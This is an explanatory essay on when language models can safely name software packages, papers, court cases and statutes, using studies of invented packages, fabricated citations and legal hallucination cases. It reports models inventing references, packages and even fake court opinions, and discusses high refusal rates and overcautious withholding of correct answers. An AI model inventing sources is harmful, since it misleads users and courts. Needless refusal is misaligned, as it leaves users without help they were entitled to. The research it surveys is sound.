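As a model processes text, it computes many numbers, called activations, at each layer. Ferrando and colleagues searched these for signs that the model recognised a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted each one as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

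Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known things and others almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

These features influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

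Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. So the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about the unfamiliar Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, Claude named a more or less random sport, in one case chess.

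The same mechanism can go wrong without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his. For a less famous researcher, it answered that it didn't know. This account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

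More recent work supports the difference between recognising a name and knowing the facts. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity in the Bielik models was at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 or more at every model size. But the smallest model gave five acceptable answers out of five for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, compared with 33 for the largest. Among the famous athletes, no internal measure reliably predicted which answers would be wrong.

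The same study also compared obscure real athletes with invented ones, which matters more for judging whether a name is real. The AUC for that comparison was only 0.70 to 0.82, and a detector trained on labelled examples reached 0.82 to 0.91. Few people outside one field have heard of a package like lasio, so it is closer to the obscure athletes than to the famous ones. A strong familiarity signal is good evidence that a name exists, but a weak one doesn't show that the name is invented.

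A model can also have the signal and make little use of it, as the Bielik models did when they answered almost every question. Of the 12 models in Brzezinka's second study, only Gemma-4-12B regularly declined. Shifting its activations towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way cut its refusal rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. Developers therefore seem able to adjust how readily a model declines without changing what it recognises.

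In most of these experiments, the name was already in the question. The borehole user supplies no name, so the model would have to write one before anyone could test it. Obeso and colleagues studied a situation closer to this. They trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, to read Llama's activations and flag unsupported details as the model wrote them. On the three tests in the table, the probe scored 0.95, 0.87 and 0.87. A version that also adjusted the model slightly did better. The labels behind these scores were imperfect, since the labelling model caught only about 81% of the errors that the researchers had planted in a separate set of texts.

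At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the linear probe caught 65% of the unsupported ones in long factual answers. If it did equally well on package names, and 80 of every 100 names a model suggested were real, it would pass 72 real names and 7 invented ones. The chance that a name is real, *p*, would then rise from 80% to 91% for names that pass and fall to 38% for names the probe flags.

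That would meet the 0.80 threshold for the library suggestion, but not the 0.99 threshold for the court filing. To reach 0.99 with the same rate of false alarms, the probe would have to catch about 96% of invented names. Even then, it would mostly miss names that are real but wrong for the answer, such as laspy. Obeso and colleagues built the probe to find details that are themselves false, and the error with laspy is in what the answer claims about it.

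Stricter settings also block correct answers. When the researchers used their detector to stop Llama from answering doubtful trivia questions, cutting the error rate meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

### The pull towards famous names

When a cautious model withholds a correct answer, the answer is usually about something less famous. Suppose two packages would suit the user equally well, and the model is 95% sure of the well-known one's name and 60% sure of the other's. If it only gives names it is at least 80% sure of, it will always name the first package and never mention the second. This happens even if the model has no preference for famous things, because the first package's fame is what made the model sure of its name.

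If a model has read more about one of the packages lasio and welly, say lasio, it could be sure only of that one, and would then recommend it even to users who would be better off with welly.

Citations already show this kind of bias. Niimi cites research by Algaba and colleagues, who found that language models reproduce and exaggerate people's habit of citing well-known papers. If readers cite what the model suggests, those papers appear even more often in later training text, and the next model will assign them even higher probability.

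Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A higher confidence threshold moves a model towards the second failure. Each recommendation becomes more reliable, but people who need a new package or a paper by an unknown author are less likely to hear about it.

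A description can reduce the problem, because "search PyPI for a package that reads well logs" leads to welly and las-py as easily as to lasio. A lookup can too, if the model searches for what the user needs rather than only checking the name it already had in mind.

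## Naming software packages

Registries such as PyPI list every package they offer, so researchers can check millions of the package names that models give. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave coding tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

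Code doesn't always show which package it needs, because an import statement names a module, and the package that contains it may have a different name. The researchers therefore collected names from install commands and asked each model which packages its code required. They compared the answers with the full lists from PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, and 19.7% of them matched no package. This rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

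Few of the invented names were spelling mistakes. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half were at least six characters away from any. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Less than 0.2% were packages that PyPI had since removed, so outdated training text explains very little.

The Python rates may be somewhat too high. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that PyPI doesn't list the standard library, the modules that come with Python, so a count based on PyPI alone can treat a real module such as "math" as an invention. When they corrected for this in their tests of eight small open models, the average Python rate fell from 32.3% to 24.7%.

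Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether models repeat invented package names. They took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name returned all ten times in 43% of cases and never returned in 39%. Asking a model the same question again would therefore expose many inventions, but it would make the most persistent ones look trustworthy. Different models invented the same name less often. For 81% of the distinct invented names, only one of the 16 models produced the name.

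### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

The same researchers tried three remedies on two open models. For retrieval, they built a database from the 20,000 most popular Python packages and added five relevant entries to each prompt. For self-checking, they asked the model whether each name was valid and let it try again up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on earlier answers with the invented names removed.

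| Share of names that were invented | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because the model classified almost every name as valid. Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few users would accept DeepSeek's loss to get fewer invented packages. The loss may be avoidable, since *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen and Koushanfar, 2026) reports a way of unlearning invented names that removes 88% of them without lowering coding scores.

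Djire and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the average rate across four programming languages from 29.7% to 18.1%, but raised the JavaScript rate for seven of the eight models. They suspect a fault in their npm index or in how they searched it.

A model that invents fewer package names doesn't necessarily make better suggestions, because it can avoid inventing names by suggesting none. Djire and colleagues therefore compared the suggestions with the ten real packages whose descriptions best matched each task. Only about 15% of the suggested names were among those ten. This measure can miss suitable packages whose descriptions are worded differently, but the result suggests that many of the real packages named would still be poor answers.

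### Newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. These are the results from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, which replaces all the earlier figures:

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
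|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

DeepSeek's open model does about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap of 2024 has closed. The best rate has hardly changed, from GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% to Claude Haiku's 3.63%. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. The newer models may also have seen the tasks in training, which would make their rates look better than they are.

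All five models invented more package names in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of what Spracklen and colleagues found. Churilov suggests that Python's mixture of naming styles gives a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name.

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the fourth. It declined, or gave no usable code, for 31.51% of the tasks. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the share of mentions, but it counts as an answer without an invented name. If refusals are left out, GPT-5.4-mini's share of answers with an invented name rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, and it drops from first place to third. Its refusals may not reflect good judgement, because Churilov ran the model at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and nobody knows how many of the refused tasks it could have done correctly.

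Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, and the new version lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The earlier versions relied on package lists from 2025, so they counted any package created after those lists but before the experiment as made up. For the new version, Churilov looked up each remaining candidate in the live registries and counted a name as absent only if two different lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

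The live check accounts for only part of the drop. Across the five models, the new version removed 1,592 names that had been counted as invented. Of these, 19% were packages that had existed when the model named them, and another 19% were strings that the registries wouldn't accept as package names. The largest group, 57%, were the import names of real packages. For example, Python programmers install scikit-learn but write "import sklearn" in their code, so a model that writes that line has made no mistake. An import name can still cause trouble in an install command, which fetches whatever package has that exact name.

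All five models invented the same 104 names. These are only about 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package. Checking a name with a second model would therefore often fail to reveal the first one's mistake. Just over half of the shared names are one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that some come from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name, which every model's training data would include.

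### What an invented package can cost

When a model invents a package name, the install command usually fails and the user loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, so an attacker could publish malicious code under an invented name, a practice known as slopsquatting. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. More of these packages could contain malware, because he didn't inspect the contents of 22 of them. Researchers may also have reserved some of the names to protect users.

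The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered about 1% of the names on the list and about 1% of the others. This comparison could only have detected a large increase in registrations.

A wrong library wasted 40 minutes of the borehole user's time, and the threshold was 0.80. Suppose that cleaning up after malware takes 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. If one invented name in 2,282 leads to malware, the average loss rises by about four minutes and the threshold rises to 0.82. If all 25 registered packages were malicious, the loss would rise by about 110 minutes and the threshold would rise to 0.94. A company that holds customers' data could lose far more than four weeks' work, so its threshold should be even higher.

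### Real packages that are the wrong choice

Spracklen and colleagues found that models suggesting fewer distinct packages also invented fewer, and they recommend that models keep to a smaller set of well-known ones. But a well-known package may not suit the task.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, by Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), tested eight models on 525 Python tasks without telling them which library to use. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. Each model used fewer than 40 different libraries across all the tasks.

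A reference solution is only one way to do a task. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, although other wordings produced similar preferences. Using NumPy unnecessarily does little harm beyond giving the user one more package to install and update. The models' recommendations in prose were a poor guide to the libraries they used in code, which is more worrying because someone who asks for the best library and then asks for a program may get two different answers.

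A model can name a suitable package but give a bad version number. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 tasks from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version beside each import. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks got at least one version with a known security flaw. Most of these flaws were public before the model's training data ended. The models also tended to pick the same old releases. For the popular package `requests`, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0. The tasks only involved libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so the rates for packages in general are probably lower.

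Leaving out the version made the answers safer. When the researchers asked for a separate list of requirements instead, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of the libraries, down from 95%. The researchers filled in the latest release for the rest, and the share of tasks with a known flaw fell from 46% to 28%. A package name alone is less specific, but it lets the package manager look up the version, which the model is poor at recalling. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference.

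Coding agents, which can run commands as well as write code, show the same contrast between memory and lookup. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs. It never did so with packages from PyPI or npm, because it mostly installed them with commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code, has no such command, so the agent wrote version numbers from memory, and all 30 runs were out of date. In one case, it specified version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. However, the agents sometimes deliberately chose an older release because the rest of the project needed it.

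Whole packages can become outdated, as pylas did, but models also get functions wrong in packages that are still current. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on 270 recent changes to Python libraries, including functions that the developers had renamed or retired. Although the prompt described each change, on average only 43% of the code examples ran. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66%. Some models ignored the change or used the old function. A model that recalls the right package may therefore still need the package's documentation to write working code, and should check the code against that documentation afterwards.

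### When the user supplies the wrong name

Users sometimes half-remember a package or assume that a JavaScript package has a Python version. Djire and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with 4,000 prompts that told small models to install and use packages that didn't exist. The share of Mistral-7B's package names that were false rose from 8–25% under ordinary prompts to 47–77% under these, depending on the programming language. The model may sometimes just be repeating the name the user gave, but the user still gets an install command for a package that doesn't exist. Retrieval cut the rate of false names in Python from 77% to 11% for one of Google's small Gemma models, though it helped much less in Ruby.

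A coding assistant should therefore check that any package named in a request exists. If it can't check, it should say that it doesn't recognise the package and ask what the user needs the package to do. Larger models may resist these prompts better, but Djire and colleagues didn't test any.

### What a coding assistant should do

Even if about 96% of the names a model gives are real, naming packages freely may not be safe for low-stakes tasks, because the errors aren't spread evenly. All 16 models in the study by Spracklen and colleagues invented more Python names when the topic had become popular recently. Naming a package for a specialised file format is also likely to be riskier than naming NumPy. The 96% also includes real packages that don't suit the task.

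An assistant can reasonably name a package from memory when the package is very well known, people normally use it for the task at hand, and a person will see the name before anything is installed. It should leave out the version unless the project requires a particular one, and give both the install name and the import name if they differ. An agent that installs packages itself should look the name up first, even when the choice seems obvious, because there may be nobody else checking.

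When the assistant is unsure of a package's name and can't look it up, it should describe what the user needs the package to do. In code, an import statement has to contain an exact name, but the assistant can write the rest of the program and leave one function empty, with a comment such as "read a LAS 2.0 well log and return the depths and measurements". The user can then fill it in with whichever package they find. A made-up placeholder in the import line would be worse, because the user might try to install it.

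The standard library is often the best choice for small jobs, such as reading a JSON file or counting the days between two dates. Its modules need no installation, so a wrong name can't bring in someone else's package. Current agents already do without packages fairly often. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 added no package in 34 of 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 that involved npm.

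For harder jobs, the assistant's own code may contain mistakes that the developers of an established package fixed years ago. For example, it should not write its own encryption just to avoid naming a package. The borehole request is in between. LAS files are plain text, so a few lines of standard Python could read one simple file. For hundreds of files from different companies, it would be worth checking the name of a package such as lasio and using it.

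## Naming papers, court cases and statutes

A wrong package name usually fails at the install command, but a wrong reference can go unnoticed in a bibliography or a court filing for months, until somebody tries to find the source. A reference also has more parts to get wrong. A paper has a title, authors, a year and a journal, and a legal citation may include a court, a volume, a page or a section number.

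### How often models invent papers

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews, which contained 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantial errors. Both models are long out of date, but later ones have continued to invent references when they work from memory.

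Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten newer models without web search. The models gave 69,557 citations in response to prompts on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser looked for each citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three large databases of scholarly work. The share that matched no real paper ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models and those that specialise in reasoning, which may do better.

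These rates include many garbled references to real papers. Naser scored each match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as invented. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year would score only 60. When Naser lowered the pass mark to 65, the rates fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%. A separate check confirmed that 71 of 75 references scoring 65 to 79 were real, so the lower mark seems better for someone who only wants to find the paper. Someone compiling a bibliography would want a mark above 80, because a reference with the wrong year can still score 80.

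Almost nine in ten of the references that failed at 80 were recognisable distortions of real papers, and only 6% resembled no paper in the databases. Where the reference was a distortion, the model had learned something about the paper, and it might have done better to describe the subject and say roughly when the work appeared.

Naser found that models invented 74.1% of references when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for seminal ones, but doesn't state the number of citations behind either rate. Both rates are higher than the 42% for all 69,557 citations, so the total must include other citations. These probably came from prompts that supplied a list of papers and told the model to pick five, which left little room for invention. If so, the overall rates are too low for a model citing from memory. GPT-5-mini gave only about half as many citations as most of the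 other models, so picks from the supplied lists may account for much of its good score. All ten models did worse on recent papers than on seminal ones, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a much wider range when they asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ran from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

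The choice of models explains part of the gap between the two studies, since Naser didn't test any of the six worst performers in GhostCite. The studies also covered different subjects, and GhostCite's average rate was 29% for research on computers and language but 80% for research on digital libraries. GhostCite's prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade an empty answer, whereas Naser asked for at least eight and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. GhostCite also compared only titles, not authors or years.

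GhostCite and Naser's audit both tested DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's rate was 14.2% in GhostCite and 28.9% in Naser's audit, while Llama's was 45.8% and 33.5%. The differences go in opposite directions, so they can't be explained just by one study being stricter. A model's rate on one set of topics and prompts is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

A newer model isn't always safer either. In Naser's audit, OpenAI's small models improved from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's worsened from 48.8% to 56.8% between Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5.

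GhostCite confirms that recent papers are the riskiest to name. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Nearly all of the models were released in 2025, so their training text could have included few papers from that year. A model is therefore most likely to give an invalid reference when a user asks for the latest work on a subject.

### Lists of references

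People usually ask for several papers at once. If a model invents 11.4% of its references, and each one is wrong independently of the others, the chance that a list of ten is entirely real is

(1 − 0.114)^10 ≈ 0.30

The model would have to get each reference right about 99% of the time to give the user a 90% chance of an entirely real list.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because a model knows some topics much better than others. Suppose it invents none of its references on half of the topics people ask about and 22.8% of them on the other half. The average is still 11.4%, but now about 54% of its lists contain only real references. These are all of the lists on the topics it knows well and about 8% of the others.

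Some real lists show this bunching. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models in March 2026 for exactly ten papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with brain injuries and similar conditions. They turned off web search, asked for papers from 2020 or later and told the models not to make anything up. Two specialists checked all 300 references by hand.

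| Model | References invented | Lists with no inventions, if errors were independent | Lists with no inventions, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 4.3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 0.4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 0.01 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

DeepSeek's errors look independent, but Grok's clearly don't. Grok invented none of its ten references on dangerous pressure inside the skull but nine of its ten on brain monitoring. Ten lists per model is a small sample, so the observed counts are rough.

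A list with no invented references can still contain mistakes. Seifi and Seyfi counted every error, including misspelled names and wrong page numbers, and found at least one in 55% of the references. Only three of the 30 lists were completely correct.

Because errors cluster, a user who looks up two references and can't find one of them has good reason to distrust the rest of the list. For the same reason, someone who asks for ten papers on an obscure topic may be better off with the two or three that the model can give with high confidence, followed by a description of what else to look for. The prompts in these studies discouraged that answer by requiring a minimum or exact number of references.

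### Telling real references from invented ones

A user who can't search a database can still check titles by comparing answers. Of the titles that only one of Naser's models gave, 16.5% were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Asking the same model again also helped. Of the titles that a model gave in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

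These figures may overstate how well the method works. Naser doesn't report excluding the prompts that supplied a list, and models that pick from the same list of real papers will tend to give matching answers.

GhostCite had no such lists, but its results support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues measured repetition on a scale where 0 means that a model never gave the same title twice. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for its real references and 0.04 for its invented ones, so it hardly ever repeated an invented title. DeepSeek scored 0.58 and 0.23, so repetition is a weaker sign that a paper it cites is real.

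Models often repeat the same invented package name many times, unlike invented paper titles. Length may explain the difference, because a package name is often a single word, while a paper's title has many words that can change from one attempt to the next.

A user who keeps only the titles that several models agree on will also tend to miss lesser-known papers. The real papers in Naser's audit had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100.

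A 95.6% chance that the paper exists meets the 80% threshold for the library suggestion but not the 99% threshold for the court filing. Several models can also agree on a real paper that doesn't support the user's claim.

The look of a reference is a weaker clue to whether it is real. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54% of the invented references had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the others. But all eight references that DeepSeek invented had an identifier. In Naser's audit, "et al." appeared in 22% of the real references and only 5% of the invented ones. That difference is too small to show whether a particular reference is real, and a model could easily learn to add the phrase.

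Asking a model to judge a finished reference did not help in GhostCite. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models classified an average of 38 correctly, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing. The references came from published papers, so authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid ones, which may have made the test unusually hard.

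### Invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the study uses the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributes the later increase to invented references. It estimates that papers in four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data ended in August, and the estimate assumes the trend continued through December.

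In August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, were invented. The estimated share was 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law. These rates are far below the rates at which models invent references, presumably because authors find most references in other ways and discard some of the bad ones. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers, so a few careless authors don't explain them.

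Journals removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Other studies looked at particular conferences and relied on people to confirm each case:

- Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. The share with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.
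- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* covers 100 invented references in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found about 300 affected papers among 17,842 from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

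Language models aren't responsible for all of these. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that give the same wrong title for a well-known paper on image recognition, and traced the error to a website whose "cite" button gives that title. They also found a reference to a non-existent conference paper in an article from 2022, before most researchers had used a chatbot.

Once an invented reference is in print, it becomes harder to detect. Google Scholar lists works that appear only in other papers' bibliographies, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries don't correspond to any real publication. Finding a title in a search therefore doesn't prove that the paper exists. The user or the model has to find the paper itself, or at least its page on a publisher's site.

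Invented references also affect who gets credit. When Zhao and colleagues could match the authors named in invented references to real people, those people had 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The valid references in the same papers also tended to name prominent authors, so a model's bias towards famous names can distort a bibliography even when every entry is real.

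Someone who submits a paper with an invented reference can face much worse than an embarrassing correction. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that such a reference can amount to provable misconduct under US federal rules when the submitted paper uses its citations as data.

### Court cases

The best-known example from the courts is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each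 judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

A model that can invent a case can invent its text as well, so asking the same model for a copy is no check.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A case normally qualifies if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, usually a fake citation. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database leaves out fake citations with no link to AI and accusations on which the court made no finding, and it can't include inventions nobody noticed.

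On 17 May 2026 the database listed 1,455 cases. In October the legal software company Vaquill found 2,184 there, of which 1,492 were American. By 23 November the total was 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The United States may be over-represented because its court records are easier to search.

The database doesn't count correct citations, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these totals. The database is more useful for tracking changes over time. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he credits the decline largely to better models and tools. The recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. He also told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think the total is very high.

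Hicks points out that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. They may not have a subscription to a legal database and may not recognise an implausible citation. If a model gives them an uncertain case name and tells them to check it, they may not know how.

Professionals also make this mistake. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a $21 million High Court dispute in London between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

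Searching for a case by name has become less reliable, for much the same reason as searching for a paper by title. The fake case *Varghese* now appears in a real court decision because Judge Castel had to discuss it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal database Westlaw puts a notice at the top of such decisions to warn readers about the unverified citations. A model that searches only for the name could find the judge's criticism and treat it as proof that the case is real.

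Confirming that a case exists also doesn't show what the court decided. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records seven instances of misrepresented case law besides the fabricated decisions. A lawyer who checked only that each case was real would probably have missed the misrepresentations.

### Statutes and section numbers

Models also invent statutes, and some of the English cases that Bot Mutiny describes involved acts that don't exist. An invented statute often resembles a real one. British Columbia, for instance, has a Fraudulent Conveyance Act and a Fraudulent Preference Act, so a model that has learned how the province names its laws could easily produce a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", which doesn't exist. These errors are fairly easy to catch because governments publish lists of the acts in force.

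A wrong section number is harder to catch automatically. In England, section 9 of the Theft Act 1968 defines burglary and section 8 defines robbery. If a model cites section 8 for burglary, a program that only checks whether the section exists will miss the error, though a person who opened the act would see it at once. Almost any wrong number within an act's range would pass the same check, because sections usually run in sequence.

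We can't use the audits of papers or the databases of court decisions to estimate how often models get section numbers wrong. Naser's audit didn't cover law, and Charlotin collects errors without counting correct citations. The error rate probably differs greatly between a famous provision that thousands of web pages mention and a minor one in a long act.

Without a measured rate, a model can at least treat the act and the section as separate claims. Suppose it assigns a 98% probability to the act being right and, if the act is right, 80% to the section. The chance that both are right is 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78%, so with a threshold of 80% the model should name the act but not the section number. It can write "the section of the Theft Act 1968 that defines burglary", which is still precise, and the user can find the number in the act's table of contents.

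The same approach works for the smaller parts of other references. A model may be sure of a case but not of the page where the judge made a particular point, or sure of a paper but not of its volume number. It can give the part it is sure of and describe the rest. It should not quote a judge from memory, because one wrong word makes the quotation false even if the case is right.

Legislatures also amend and renumber sections, so a model that cites a section from memory should name the jurisdiction and say how recent its information is.

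### When to describe and when to cite

A description is often the better answer for someone who wants to understand a subject. Suppose the earlier request for a case on landlord liability came from a student preparing for a class. The model could explain that, in many common-law jurisdictions, the answer depends partly on whether the landlord kept control of the place where the accident happened. It could also suggest searching for "common areas" and "duty to repair" along with the jurisdiction's name. The student learns something straight away, and the search will turn up cases that are still good law there.

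Describing a line of research can be more useful than naming a single paper, especially when no one paper settles the question. Someone interested in how people choose between precise and vague answers could search for psychology experiments on "grain size" in memory. That search would lead to the studies by Goldsmith and colleagues, even if the model couldn't remember any of their titles correctly.

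Models can leave out citations when told to. Naser asked the ten models to explain the same 101 topics without citing anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that asking for citations causes models to invent them. But the prompt forbade citations, so the result doesn't show what the models would do if they were free to choose whether to cite. Naser also didn't check whether the explanations were correct.

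A model can invent a doctrine or a line of research as well as a title. "Several studies have found that this treatment works" names no paper, so it is harder to disprove than a made-up reference, but it is still false if no such studies exist. The model should describe research findings only if it has good reason to believe the research exists. If it isn't sure what the studies found, it can describe the question they address instead.

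Sometimes a user needs a citation, and a description may help them search for it but can't replace it. A judge can't look up "a line of cases on landlord liability", and the readers of a paper need to see exactly which study supports a claim. A user who half-remembers an article needs to find that one.

The need for a citation doesn't improve the model's memory, and the threshold for the court filing is still 0.99. If the model can't look the case up, it should write the argument and leave a visible gap, such as "[case needed: landlord's duty to repair shared stairs]". The lawyer will notice the gap before filing, but might not notice a fake case.

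The model can name papers much more freely when they are for private reading. If a right reference saves ten minutes and an invented one wastes five minutes of searching, a title is worth giving when its probability of being right is above 5/15, or about 0.33. Even a doubtful title can therefore be worth giving, if the model marks it as doubtful.

A reading list can turn into a bibliography. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of the 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted citing papers that an AI had suggested and they had not read. The sample was small, but suppose that one user in six does this and that an invented reference in print takes 300 minutes to correct. The average loss then rises from 5 minutes to about 54, and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.84. A model that knows the list is only for reading can use the lower threshold, so it is worth asking the user what the list is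 for.

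## Naming drugs and people

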